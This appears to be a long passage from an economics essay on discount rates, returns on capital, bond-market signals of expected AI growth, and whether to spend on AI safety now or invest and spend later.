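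In his median case, growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, which would count as explosive. If robots can do everything, he thinks growth could be millions of times faster than now, or slower.

### Why new goods keep extra money useful

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines that the people of the Golden Horde, a medieval Mongol state, consumed nothing but horses. An economist there would have found that more horses made people better off, but that there was a ceiling on how well off they could get. A middle-class life today seems better than one with unlimited horses and nothing else, so later inventions must have raised that ceiling.

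They also gave people more to do with their money. In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over the available products, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they already consume of each. If the range of products grows at rate n, the discount rate becomes

r = ρ + η(g − n)

When spending and the range of products both double, people consume the same amount of each product, so an extra dollar is worth as much to them as it was before.

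Suppose spending per person grows 10% a year and the range of products grows 6%. After fifty years, people consume about 7 times as much of each product. If η is 1.5, a dollar sacrificed today must yield 20 dollars by then to be worthwhile, compared with 1,800 dollars if the range of products stays fixed.

A new product widens the range of products only if having more of the old ones can't make up for its absence. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't widen the range, because two ordinary loaves would serve as well. Nobody knows how much of what AI invents would meet this test.

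Trammell suggests estimating n from interest rates, which are lower than the usual rule predicts. If people save at 2% interest, spending grows 2% a year, ρ is 1% and η is 1.5, then n would have to be about 1.3%. But low interest rates have other possible explanations, and not every explanation supports sacrifice. People may be saving because they fear a rare disaster, for which Freeman and Groom take half a percentage point off their discount rate. Or they may expect to need more money later to keep up with richer neighbours. In that case an extra dollar would remain valuable to each descendant, but giving one to every descendant wouldn't change where they stand relative to one another.

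The British estimate of η from saving doesn't capture the effect of new products, because it compares how fast spending grew in years with high and low interest rates. A steady flow of new products would raise spending growth equally in all those years and leave the comparison unchanged. An η of 1.6 therefore describes how fast money loses value when the range of products stays the same, so we can't use it alone to predict how much less a dollar will be worth to people in fifty years.

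Stern and Taylor linked refusing to pay for richer descendants with helping today's poor. New products would also weaken that link. In Trammell's model, people can favour helping both today's poor and richer descendants, because a dollar is worth much more to the poor than to the rich at any one time, but its value falls slowly from one generation to the next.

### What the price of safety implies about the past

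In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) look for a measure of progress that doesn't depend on real GDP. They start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which, like the price of a life-year, equals the wellbeing at stake divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Lifetime wellbeing is therefore the VSL multiplied by that marginal utility.

Interest rates give an estimate of how marginal utility changes. People are willing to lend at an interest rate i only if it makes up for their impatience, ρ, and for the fall in what a dollar is worth to them. The value of a dollar must therefore fall at i − ρ a year, which gives

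growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula needs no price index and includes anything that makes life more worth living, from antibiotics to political freedom. In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones estimate that the American VSL grew 6% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. With interest at 4.7% and ρ at 1%, this implies that lifetime utility grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. If the VSL rose only in proportion to income, lifetime utility grew about fivefold. The usual method, which puts consumption into a fixed utility function, gives roughly a doubling.

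They interpret the difference as a sign that new and better goods raised the maximum level of wellbeing. But errors in the interest rate compound over 84 years, so a change of one percentage point alters the final answer by a factor of 2.3. In their main estimate, they add one point to the rate on short-term government debt because investors accept a low return on such debt for its convenience. If the right rate is four points above the government rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

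The timing of the gains is also suspicious. According to the slides, lifetime utility rose almost ninefold by 1980 and then fell by about a fifth, even though Americans have since become richer and live longer. The fall may be due to a change of source, since the figures up to 1980 come from a single study of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubted that anyone could learn much by combining the two sources.

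The result for 1940 to 1980 holds up better. Trammell replaced government debt with an imaginary safe asset that paid 7% a year and set ρ to zero, both of which lower the estimate. Lifetime utility still rose 61%, against 46% by the usual method. He also lists explanations that don't involve better lives. People may fear death more than they used to, for instance because they stopped believing in heaven, or they may have changed their minds about how dangerous some jobs are. He takes the result as a little evidence for each of these.

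A fivefold rise in wellbeing would not by itself make a descendant's extra dollar more valuable. In the formula, an extra dollar loses value at the rate i − ρ. Trammell and Jones use an average inflation-adjusted interest rate of 0.9%, slightly less than their ρ of 1%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that an extra dollar was worth about as much to Americans in 2024 as in 1940. Under the usual rule, with η at 1.5 and growth of 2%, it would have lost 3% of its value every year and been worth a twelfth as much by 2024.

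If the interest rate is instead four points above the rate on government debt, a dollar lost 2.9% of its value a year, almost exactly as the usual rule predicts. This assumption therefore supports the usual wealth term, but it also implies that American lives are less than half as good as in 1940, which few people would believe. Those who don't must conclude either that money lost value more slowly than the usual rule predicts or that something is wrong with the VSL figures. Those figures are weak enough to make the second conclusion reasonable.

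### Findings that would change the argument

Better data on the very rich would help most. If people who spend millions a year still behave as though η were 1.5 or more, the case against sacrifice would be stronger, because their behaviour would give some support to the largest part of the extrapolation. The case would be weaker if η fell towards 1 or below at high incomes.

Household budgets during an AI boom would provide evidence about whether new goods help extra money keep its value. Extra money would lose value about as fast as the usual rule predicts if AI mostly made existing products cheaper and people bought more of them, but more slowly if people kept moving their spending to things that did not exist a few years earlier. New goods could also make rich people less willing to spend money on safety, so they don't strengthen every argument for acting on behalf of descendants.

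Better measurements of the value of a statistical life since 1980 would also help. If that value grew faster than current figures suggest, a high interest rate would no longer imply that lives got worse, and the usual wealth term would be easier to defend.

Until such evidence exists, people can average what a descendant's dollar might be worth, as they would with uncertain growth rates. If there is a 90% chance that it is worth 1/1,800 of a dollar today and a 10% chance that new goods keep it at 1/20, the average is about 1/180. A one-in-ten chance that Trammell is right therefore cuts the total payoff a project needs to break even by nine tenths. Over fifty years, the required return falls from 15% a year to a little over 10%.

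## High returns on capital and the case for investing instead

Few investments today earn 15% a year, or even 10%, so at today's returns almost no saving for much richer descendants would be worthwhile. But an economy that grows explosively may also offer much higher returns, especially if machines can build more machines. Fast growth alone therefore doesn't show that saving is a mistake.

### What society requires and what capital earns

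People often use the term "discount rate" for two different quantities. The consumption discount rate, ρ + ηg, measures how fast an extra dollar of consumption loses value to society. The return on capital measures how many later dollars an investment produces. Earlier formulas used r for the consumption discount rate. From here on, r is the return on capital, and an investment is worthwhile only if r exceeds ρ + ηg.

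With growth at 10%, η at 1.5 and ρ at 1%, an investment must return at least 16% a year to be worthwhile. At that rate, a dollar grows to about 3,000 dollars over fifty years. At 12% it grows to about 400 dollars, worth 14 cents today. At 25% it grows to about 270,000 dollars, worth 90 dollars today. In both cases the people who gain are 148 times richer than the people who pay, but the second investment still does good overall because it gives them so many dollars.

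If such investments were common, people should save more, which would bring the return and the hurdle closer until they met. Extra saving lowers consumption now and raises it later, which raises growth and the hurdle with it. The return may also fall, if each additional machine earns less than the last. Dasgupta (2008) shows in *Discounting Climate Change* that the two rates are equal only when society already saves the best possible amount. It is right to discount future consumption at the return on capital only in that case.

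### When saving causes the growth

The best amount to save has a simple formula if output is proportional to capital, as it nearly is in Trammell and Korinek's economy once machines do all the work. Output is then rK, where K is the capital stock. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate sr. Consumption is a constant share of output, so it grows at that rate as well:

g = sr

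Saving is at its best level when the return equals the hurdle:

r = ρ + ηg = ρ + ηsr

Solving for s gives

s = (1 − ρ/r) / η

The table uses an η of 2 and a ρ of 1%. Its last two columns show what people save and consume each year for every 100 dollars of capital.

| Return on capital (r) | Best saving share (s) | Growth (g) | Saved | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 2 dollars | 3 dollars |
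| 30% | 48% | 14.5% | 14.50 dollars | 15.50 dollars |

The second economy grows explosively, and after fifty years its people are about 1,400 times richer. Yet the best saving share is higher than in the slow economy. A higher return makes each saved dollar produce more, but it also makes descendants richer, so they need the money less. The first effect is slightly stronger. A 48% saving share is also less of a burden on people today than it seems, because with the same capital they consume five times as much as people in the slow economy.

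In this economy, descendants are rich only because people save, and growth would be zero if everyone stopped. The argument against sacrifice relied on the assumption that descendants would be rich anyway.

The formula is much more sensitive to η than to the return. Dasgupta applies it with a return of 4% and Stern's ρ of 0.1%, and finds that the best share to save is about 97% when η is 1. He calls this absurd and concludes that η should be higher. The share falls to about 49% at an η of 2, 32% at 3 and 24% at 4. Raising the return to 30% would change each of these figures by about two percentage points at most.

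### When growth arrives anyway

Suppose instead that new technology raises everyone's income by 10% a year even if nobody saves. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, saving is then worthwhile only if capital earns more than 21%. At a 5% return, people should save nothing, whereas in the economy above they should save 40% of their income. At a 30% return, they should save just enough to raise growth from 10% to 14.5%.

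Dasgupta left this kind of technical progress out of his model, and the economist Brad DeLong criticised him for it. Dasgupta replied that adding it would let consumption grow faster than any constant rate, which no economy had done for long. Some AI researchers now expect this kind of accelerating growth.

Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, objects to Dasgupta's other assumption, that the millionth machine earns as much as the first. In the standard model that climate economists use, extra capital earns less and less, and long-run growth comes from technical progress. Leaving out depreciation and population growth, the best long-run saving share in that model is

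s = capital's share of income × (1 − ρ/r) / η

This is the earlier formula multiplied by capital's share, which is about 30% today. The best saving rate therefore can't exceed that in the long run, even with Stern's values. When Smith put those values into Nordhaus's climate model, saving never rose above 32% of output, far below 97%.

Smith's objection is good for today's economy, but it weakens as machines replace workers. If growth is 10%, η is 2 and ρ is 1%, the best share of income to save is 14% when capital earns 30% of income and 45% when it earns 95%. So the model that looked absurd for climate policy may describe a fully automated economy reasonably well.

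How much people should save therefore depends partly on where AI-driven growth comes from. If it comes mostly from better software that spreads cheaply, descendants will be rich anyway, and extra saving does little good unless returns are very high. If it comes from building enormous numbers of robots, power plants and data centres, somebody has to save to fund them. Most forecasts of explosive growth involve both.

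### Why the two rates differ in practice

Taxes are the most familiar reason. If capital earns 24% and the government takes a third of that, savers receive 16%. If their hurdle is also 16%, they have no reason to save more, although each extra dollar saved would still earn society 24%. Resources for the Future's *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis* illustrates the gap with a 3% rate at which households trade present for future consumption and a 7% return on productive capital. Part of such a gap is compensation for risk, which has nothing to do with how society values the future.

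Market prices also leave out harm to other people. Dasgupta suspects that some energy-intensive investments make money for their owners but have a negative total return to society because they damage the climate. An AI company's profits could similarly overstate its return to society if its shareholders keep the gains while everyone shares the danger.

People not yet born have no say in market interest rates. The philosopher John Broome imagined a trust fund that could borrow against their future earnings and bid on today's policies. Cowen thinks this would probably shift resources towards them, and that market rates are therefore too high for many public decisions. But he admits the exercise is partly circular, because the size of the fund depends on the discount rate the bidding is supposed to reveal. For example, if people in fifty years are 148 times richer, their yearly income is worth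 as much as ours when discounted at 10%, but only a twentieth as much at 16%.

A sudden change can also push the return on capital above the hurdle rate. Suppose automation raises the return to 30% while people, out of habit, still save 12% of their income. Output is again proportional to capital, so growth is 3.6%, and with η at 2 and ρ at 1% the hurdle rate is about 8%. Until people save more, almost any productive investment for their descendants is worthwhile.

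Expecting AI to replace human work can raise interest rates before it happens. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all human work at some unknown date. Wages will then go to whoever controls the AI, and households with more capital on that date will get a larger share. Everyone therefore saves more to get ahead of the others, but nobody succeeds because the total to be divided is fixed. The extra saving reduces what each additional unit of capital produces. Bonds give no claim on the AI's earnings, so they have to offer higher interest to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI's earnings.

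Maresca assumes this rule for dividing the earnings rather than deriving it from how ownership of AI works, so the exact figures mean little. But the mechanism is plausible. It implies that a jump in bond yields could greatly overstate how productive capital is, and that what a household gains by saving more than its neighbours does not benefit society.

### The shadow price of capital

When the return on capital is above the hurdle, a public project costs society more if its money comes from investment rather than consumption. Economists measure the difference with the shadow price of capital, the present value of the consumption that one dollar of investment would have produced.

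If a dollar of capital earned 7% forever and people consumed all the earnings, the dollar would be worth 7/3, or 2.33, at a consumption discount rate of 3%. In reality capital wears out, and people reinvest part of what it produces. Let d be the yearly rate of wear and s the share of output that people save, including what they spend on replacing worn-out capital. A dollar of capital then produces r + d a year. People consume a share 1 − s of that and reinvest the rest, so the capital shrinks each year by d − s(r + d). Discounting the resulting consumption at ρ + ηg gives

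shadow price = (1 − s)(r + d) / (ρ + ηg + d − s(r + d))

*The Shadow Price of Capital* (Newell, Pizer and Prest 2022) recommends a shadow price of 1.2 for the United States, with a range from 1.1 to 1.6. An AI boom could raise it. With a 25% return on capital, a 16% hurdle rate, 10% annual depreciation and saving equal to a fifth of output, the shadow price is about 1.5. If the return were only 12%, the shadow price would be about 0.8, and a project that displaced such investment would cost society less than the money spent.

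Suppose a government spends 100 million dollars to make automated factories more reliable, and this prevents a 20 billion dollar loss of consumption in thirty years. Discounted at the hurdle rate of 16%, the benefit is worth 165 million dollars today. The project costs 100 million if the money comes from consumption and about 147 million if it all comes from investment that earns 25%, so the benefit exceeds the cost in both cases.

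Many officials would instead discount the benefit at the 25% return on capital, which cuts it to 11 million dollars and makes the project look terrible. This method assumes that the displaced investment would have grown untouched for thirty years, but its owners would have spent much of the income along the way. According to Newell and colleagues, the method is reliable only if the benefits follow the same pattern over time as the lost returns, and the error tends to grow the longer a policy lasts. Moore, Boardman and Vining (2013), in *More appropriate discounting*, also prefer a shadow price to the 6% to 8% discount rates that some economists recommend for public projects.

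The adjustment can also apply to benefits. Newell and colleagues note in their example of an American power-plant regulation that preventing deaths may increase saving and investment. If the more reliable factories prevented a $20 billion loss of capital instead of consumption, the benefit should rise by the same factor of about 1.5.

The adjustment makes only a modest difference for projects that protect lives. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of extinction in fifty years by one in 10,000 was worth about 4% of a year's consumption. If all the money came from investment with a shadow price of 1.5, the most people should spend would fall to a little under 3%.

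The method can even strengthen the case for such projects. Shulman and Thornley discounted the benefits of their catastrophe package at 7%, the return on capital given in the 2003 American guidance. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the government reinstated that guidance in February 2025. At 7%, the benefits were $646 billion and the costs up to $400 billion. With a consumption discount rate of 3% and a shadow price of 1.2, the benefits rise to about $945 billion and the costs to $480 billion.

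### Investing now and compensating later

Suppose the government actually invested 100 million dollars at 25% and reinvested all the returns. After thirty years the fund would hold about 180 billion dollars, nine times the loss that the safer factories would have prevented, so descendants would be better off with the fund.

Nordhaus made a similar argument about climate change. According to Dasgupta, he thought it fairer and more efficient to invest first in machinery and skills, especially in poor countries, and to tighten carbon limits gradually. Dasgupta answers that rich countries have a particular responsibility for harm they help to cause.

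In the town with the buried tank, removal costs $10 million now, and the leak 46 years later causes damage that the rich residents would value at about $2.65 billion. At a 25% return, the town could cover that sum by investing about $27,000 today, less than $3 per person. At 12%, it would need to invest $10.6 million, so removing the tank would be slightly cheaper. High returns can make compensation far cheaper than prevention, even if the town gives the later harm the full weight Davidson demands.

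Parfit accepts the arithmetic but not the usual conclusion. He imagines a policy that will cause genetic deformities, for which a fixed sum would be adequate compensation. People can set aside much less today for a deformity in twenty years than for one next year. The later deformity is therefore cheaper to compensate for, but it is just as bad. If nobody will pay the compensation, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, its low cost is irrelevant. Similarly, if the townspeople leave the tank in the ground and spend the 10 million dollars on themselves, the later residents suffer the leak without compensation.

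Some benefits can't be invested. Parfit gives the example of an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. People who enjoy the view next year can't invest that enjoyment to have more of it in twenty years, so high returns on capital are no reason to count the later enjoyment for less. Cowen makes the same point about wellbeing in general, which can't earn a return the way money can.

A promise to compensate is also easy to break. The town's fund has to survive 46 years of councils with other uses for the money, and it does no good if people save less on their own because it exists. The fund also depends on the boom. If growth and returns stay ordinary, 27,000 dollars invested at 5% becomes only about 270,000. Even if the residents were then no richer than people are now, they would want about 2.5 million dollars for the damage.

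Rich people are also hard to compensate for serious injuries. The residents' price of about $325 million for a year of life applies only to small risks, and it wouldn't compensate someone who actually lost the year. With η at 1.5, people a hundred times richer than today's average American are so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that unlimited spending would improve a year by only about a fortieth. A victim would need about forty years of unlimited spending to make up for the lost one. The fund would do better to pay each of the 10,000 residents about $260,000 before the leak to accept a one-in-1,250 chance of losing a year. The residents would also have to be free to refuse the money and have the tank removed.

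No fund can compensate people for extinction. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in 2076, nobody would be left to receive the fund, and people who never come to exist can't be compensated. If people survived but lost control of the economy to AI systems, the fund's shares in automated companies might be worthless just when its beneficiaries needed them. People can invest money for some years before spending it on preventing such a disaster, but they have to spend it while prevention is still possible.

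## What bond markets show about expected AI growth

If most people expected explosive growth, they would have little reason to save, and governments would have to pay far more to borrow. The United States sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate, the return after inflation. The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). With ρ at 1% and η at 1.5, the Ramsey rule gives that rate when consumption per person grows 1.3% a year, and a rate of 16% when it grows 10% a year.

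### Why riches and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who will be much richer in ten years would rather borrow than save. Someone who will be dead has no reason to save either, except for heirs, and extinction would leave none. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. If δ is the yearly chance of extinction, the real interest rate on a safe loan is

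i = ρ + δ + ηg

In their benchmark, ρ is 1%, η is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth of 1% a year then gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

Share prices are harder to interpret. A boom might raise profits, but extinction would make every share worthless, so expectations of the two could offset each other. A boom would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. The company that builds the technology may not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government may seize it.

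Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, from a survey covering 89 countries. In their 2023 draft, when forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average. Many earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but most estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a positive relationship.

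However, changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, and the data contain nothing like explosive growth. If real rates still rose by half a point for each extra point of expected growth, an expectation of 30% growth would raise them by about 15 points, which would be obvious.

Most of the evidence on how life expectancy affects people's choices comes from individuals. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found little research on whether whole societies react the same way.

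### How much a long-term yield can hide

Real yields near 3% show that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they could still think it fairly likely. A bond's price averages what its payment would be worth to investors in each possible future. The payment would be worth almost nothing in an explosive future, so the price mostly reflects the other futures.

Suppose consumption grows 2% a year for ten years. After that, growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% for the next twenty years. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, a thirty-year bond should yield the following.

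| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 50% chance of explosive growth halves the price of a thirty-year bond, but because the effect is spread over thirty years, the annual yield rises by only 2.3 percentage points. A 50% chance of extinction before the bond pays out would have the same effect.

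In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the thirty-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. How likely investors think explosive growth or extinction is depends on the baseline, meaning the yield if nobody expected anything dramatic from AI. With a baseline of 2%, the current yield fits a 20% chance. With a baseline of 1%, it fits a chance of about 40%, and with a baseline of 2.75%, it fits a chance of zero. Since nobody knows the right baseline, bond yields can't settle whether investors put the chance at zero or at one in three.

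Halperin thinks yields show that investors aren't strongly confident of 30% growth in the next decade or so, but that yields can't easily show whether investors expect 5% growth or 2%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) goes much further, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with the arrival of human-level AI within twenty years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects the coming year, and even the thirty-year rate, then 1.6%, could have been consistent with a substantial chance of human-level AI in that time.

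### What happens to yields when AI companies release new models

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level, because interpreting them doesn't require guessing what yields would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version of their study follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side. To test whether chance could explain the results, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were releases, and measured how yields moved around those dates.

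Bond yields fell around the model releases, whereas the simple theory predicts that they would rise if each release had made investors expect faster growth. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

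Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how they changed forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. After 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and yields fell clearly around those dates. After the other 13, the forecast moved later, and yields hardly changed. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed no clear pattern around either group of releases.

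The evidence is suggestive but not strong. For all 30 releases, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. The results are stronger for the 17 encouraging releases, where the figures are under 1% and 4%. But in 2025 the companies released models so often that every trading day was within six weeks of a release, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one release from that of the next or of other news. Bond yields also move a lot for other reasons. Between 6 and 16 November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

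Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, use a different method and also find that interest rates fell around AI releases. They estimate the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Its changes in the three days around each release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although the rate has risen by about one point overall since 2020. News about government deficits explains only about a fifth of that rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. AI may still have contributed in ways that release dates don't capture. For example, according to Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, building data centres pushes rates up, though weaker investment in housing offsets this for now.

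Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they are much less sure what investors expect from it. In the simplest model, with η at 2, each release either lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. An extreme event means extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Under the first explanation, 30 releases would lower expected yearly growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth Americans are used to. It is hard to believe that investors became this pessimistic because AI was improving quickly, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

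### Why fast growth might not raise yields

The gains may go to other people. In the standard model, a single representative household owns everything, so growth makes every lender richer. A second paper by Maresca, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops this assumption. In its model, AI automates most human work and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Workers who can't invest in risky assets expect to lose their wages, so they put as much as they can into safe ones.

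Maresca's earlier model, in which households compete for shares of AI's future earnings, gives the opposite result, with one-year rates of 10% to 16%. The two models differ in what savings can buy. In the earlier one, wealth secures a larger share of AI's earnings, but bonds don't. In the later one, workers can't buy into AI at all, so safe bonds are their only protection. Because competition for wealth can raise yields by itself, a jump in yields wouldn't prove that investors expected high growth, just as low yields don't rule out that expectation.

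Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, explains low interest rates through the behavior of the rich instead of the poor. AI shifts income to the owners of capital, who save much of it, and over time their saving pushes the interest rate down. Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether faster growth might make US government debt safer by improving public finances. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

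Uncertainty can hold rates down as well, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s, Chow and colleagues' formula becomes

i = ρ + ηg − ½η²s²

With ρ at 1% and η at 2, certain growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3%. Average growth of 5% gives the same rate if its standard deviation is 20 percentage points, which is far more variation than rich countries normally experience. Wachter and Wachter infer from technology companies' spending on AI that long-term growth will average about 7%, but with substantial risk. In their model, this combination raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. Uncertainty explains the level of yields better than it explains their fall around AI releases, in which Andrews and Farboodi find it played very little role.

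Chow and colleagues also accept that new goods could keep extra money useful to rich people. Expected growth would then not raise interest rates, though expected extinction still would. Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument in 2023, they presented low rates as a sign that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

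### What a planner can use

What low yields imply about gifts to descendants depends on why they are low. If new goods keep money useful, the low yield is a reasonable discount rate for gifts to descendants in general. In Maresca's second model, it is reasonable only for gifts to workers, so a planner should be willing to sacrifice for future workers but not for future shareholders. Average growth of 11% would put the Ramsey rate at 17.5% with η at 1.5 and ρ at 1%, but workers who are not getting richer value a later dollar almost as much as one today. If rates are low because rich people like to accumulate wealth, they are weak evidence of how much good an extra dollar of consumption would do anyone.

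A bond yield is also the discount rate for a payment that arrives in every scenario. At 2.75%, a guaranteed dollar in thirty years is worth about 44 cents today. A dollar that arrives only if growth jumps to 30%, as in the table, is worth less than a fifth of a cent, even to someone certain that the jump will happen. Discounting that dollar at the bond yield would overvalue it by a factor of more than 250.

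Low yields are still useful to a government that expects faster growth than its lenders do, because borrowing looks very cheap by its own forecast. A dollar borrowed for thirty years at 2.75% leaves a debt of about 2.30 dollars. If growth is 10%, taxpayers will be 20 times richer by then, and with η at 1.5 and ρ at zero, repaying the debt will hurt them about as much as losing 2.5 cents would hurt people today. If growth stays at 2%, the figure is about 93 cents. The money still comes from people alive now, but they lend it voluntarily. Borrowing this way works only if the government borrows too little to push up yields and the taxpayers who repay the debt share in the growth.

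Bond yields are a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing extinction. If investors came to fear a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the yield might rise from 3% to 8%. An official who then discounted the benefits of AI safety at 8% would spend less on it because the danger had grown. The official should leave the extra five points out of the discount rate, as with any risk that depends on the decision being made.

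## Whether safety can wait until descendants can pay for it

If AI makes people 20 times richer within thirty years, paying for safety will hurt our descendants much less than it hurts people today. But leaving the safety work to them would delay the protection. A government could instead borrow to do the work now and leave them to repay the debt.

### What can wait

Suppose automated factories are contaminating groundwater that nobody will need for thirty years, and cleaning it costs $1 billion whenever people do it. With growth at 10%, η at 1.5 and ρ at zero, paying that sum in thirty years would reduce wellbeing about as much as paying $11 million today. If capital earns 20% a year, people could set aside $2.5 million now and let it grow to $1 billion, so cleaning the water today would be a waste.

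Some research can wait too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon search far faster, extra work now helps patients only in the years before that happens.

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord adds that people foresee distant dangers poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done then could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are even roughly right, this reason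 for delay is now much weaker.

### A danger in year 10 and riches in year 30

The AI systems that could make people rich could also kill them, and the danger may well come before the wealth. A powerful system could do harm soon after it starts running, while the wealth depends on years of building factories and power plants.

Suppose an AI catastrophe could happen only in year 10. If people avoid it, they are 20 times richer by year 30. A government has $1 billion to set aside, and capital earns 20% a year. Spending the money on safety today would lower the chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000. Each year of delay makes a dollar less useful for safety, because good opportunities disappear. The table compares a slow loss of 10% a year with a fast one of 30%, compounded continuously.

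| Plan | Money available | Cut in risk, slow loss | Cut in risk, fast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Invest, spend in year 9 | $6 billion | 2.5 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Invest, spend in year 30 | $400 billion | none | none |

The $400 billion can't lower a risk that has already passed, but it could still do good if people survive. As an ordinary gift to people 20 times richer, it would be worth about $4.5 billion of consumption today.

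Write q for the yearly rate at which a dollar becomes less useful for safety, and r for the return on capital. A dollar invested until year t then buys

e^((r − q)t)

times as much safety as a dollar spent now. Waiting wins if r is greater than q and the money arrives before the danger does. The consumption discount rate plays no part, because every plan takes the same billion from people today.

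Descendants' wealth matters if the government saves nothing and the people of year 9 pay out of their own income. They will be about 2.5 times richer than people today, so giving up a dollar will reduce their wellbeing by about a quarter as much as it would today. Waiting is then better if ρ + ηg, which is 15% here, is greater than q.

Nobody knows when the danger will strike. If it has a constant chance h of striking each year, money held until year t is still useful with probability e^(−ht), and waiting is better only if the return r is greater than q + h, where q is the rate at which opportunities shrink. If h is 7%, the danger has an even chance of striking within ten years. A return of 20% then still justifies waiting if opportunities shrink by 10% a year, but not if they shrink by 15%.

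Even when waiting is better than spending everything now, the government should usually spend some of the money now, because the first dollars spent in any year do the most good. If the safety bought at each date rises with the square root of the amount spent, the government should spend 29% of its billion now in the slow-loss case and invest the rest for year 9. In the fast-loss case, it should spend 71% now.

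### How fast opportunities disappear

Philanthropists are debating whether to spend their money now or later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill makes the case for investing now and spending most of the money once AI is rapidly speeding up research. He thinks investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that AI workers would let organisations expand without having to hire people. The case is much weaker for small donors.

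MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, according to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). Carol N thinks it should be 30% to 50%, mainly because other future donors already own AI shares. A donor's $1 billion might be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If everyone's shares grow tenfold, that donor will have $10 billion, but others will be giving away $1 trillion a year. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together hold perhaps $400 billion, so a large increase in later giving is plausible.

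If a donor's influence depends on their share of total funding, q is at least as high as r and the donor gains nothing by waiting. This describes election campaigns reasonably well, because donors compete. It fits research less well, because a useful result stays useful however much others spend. Other donors may still fund the best projects first.

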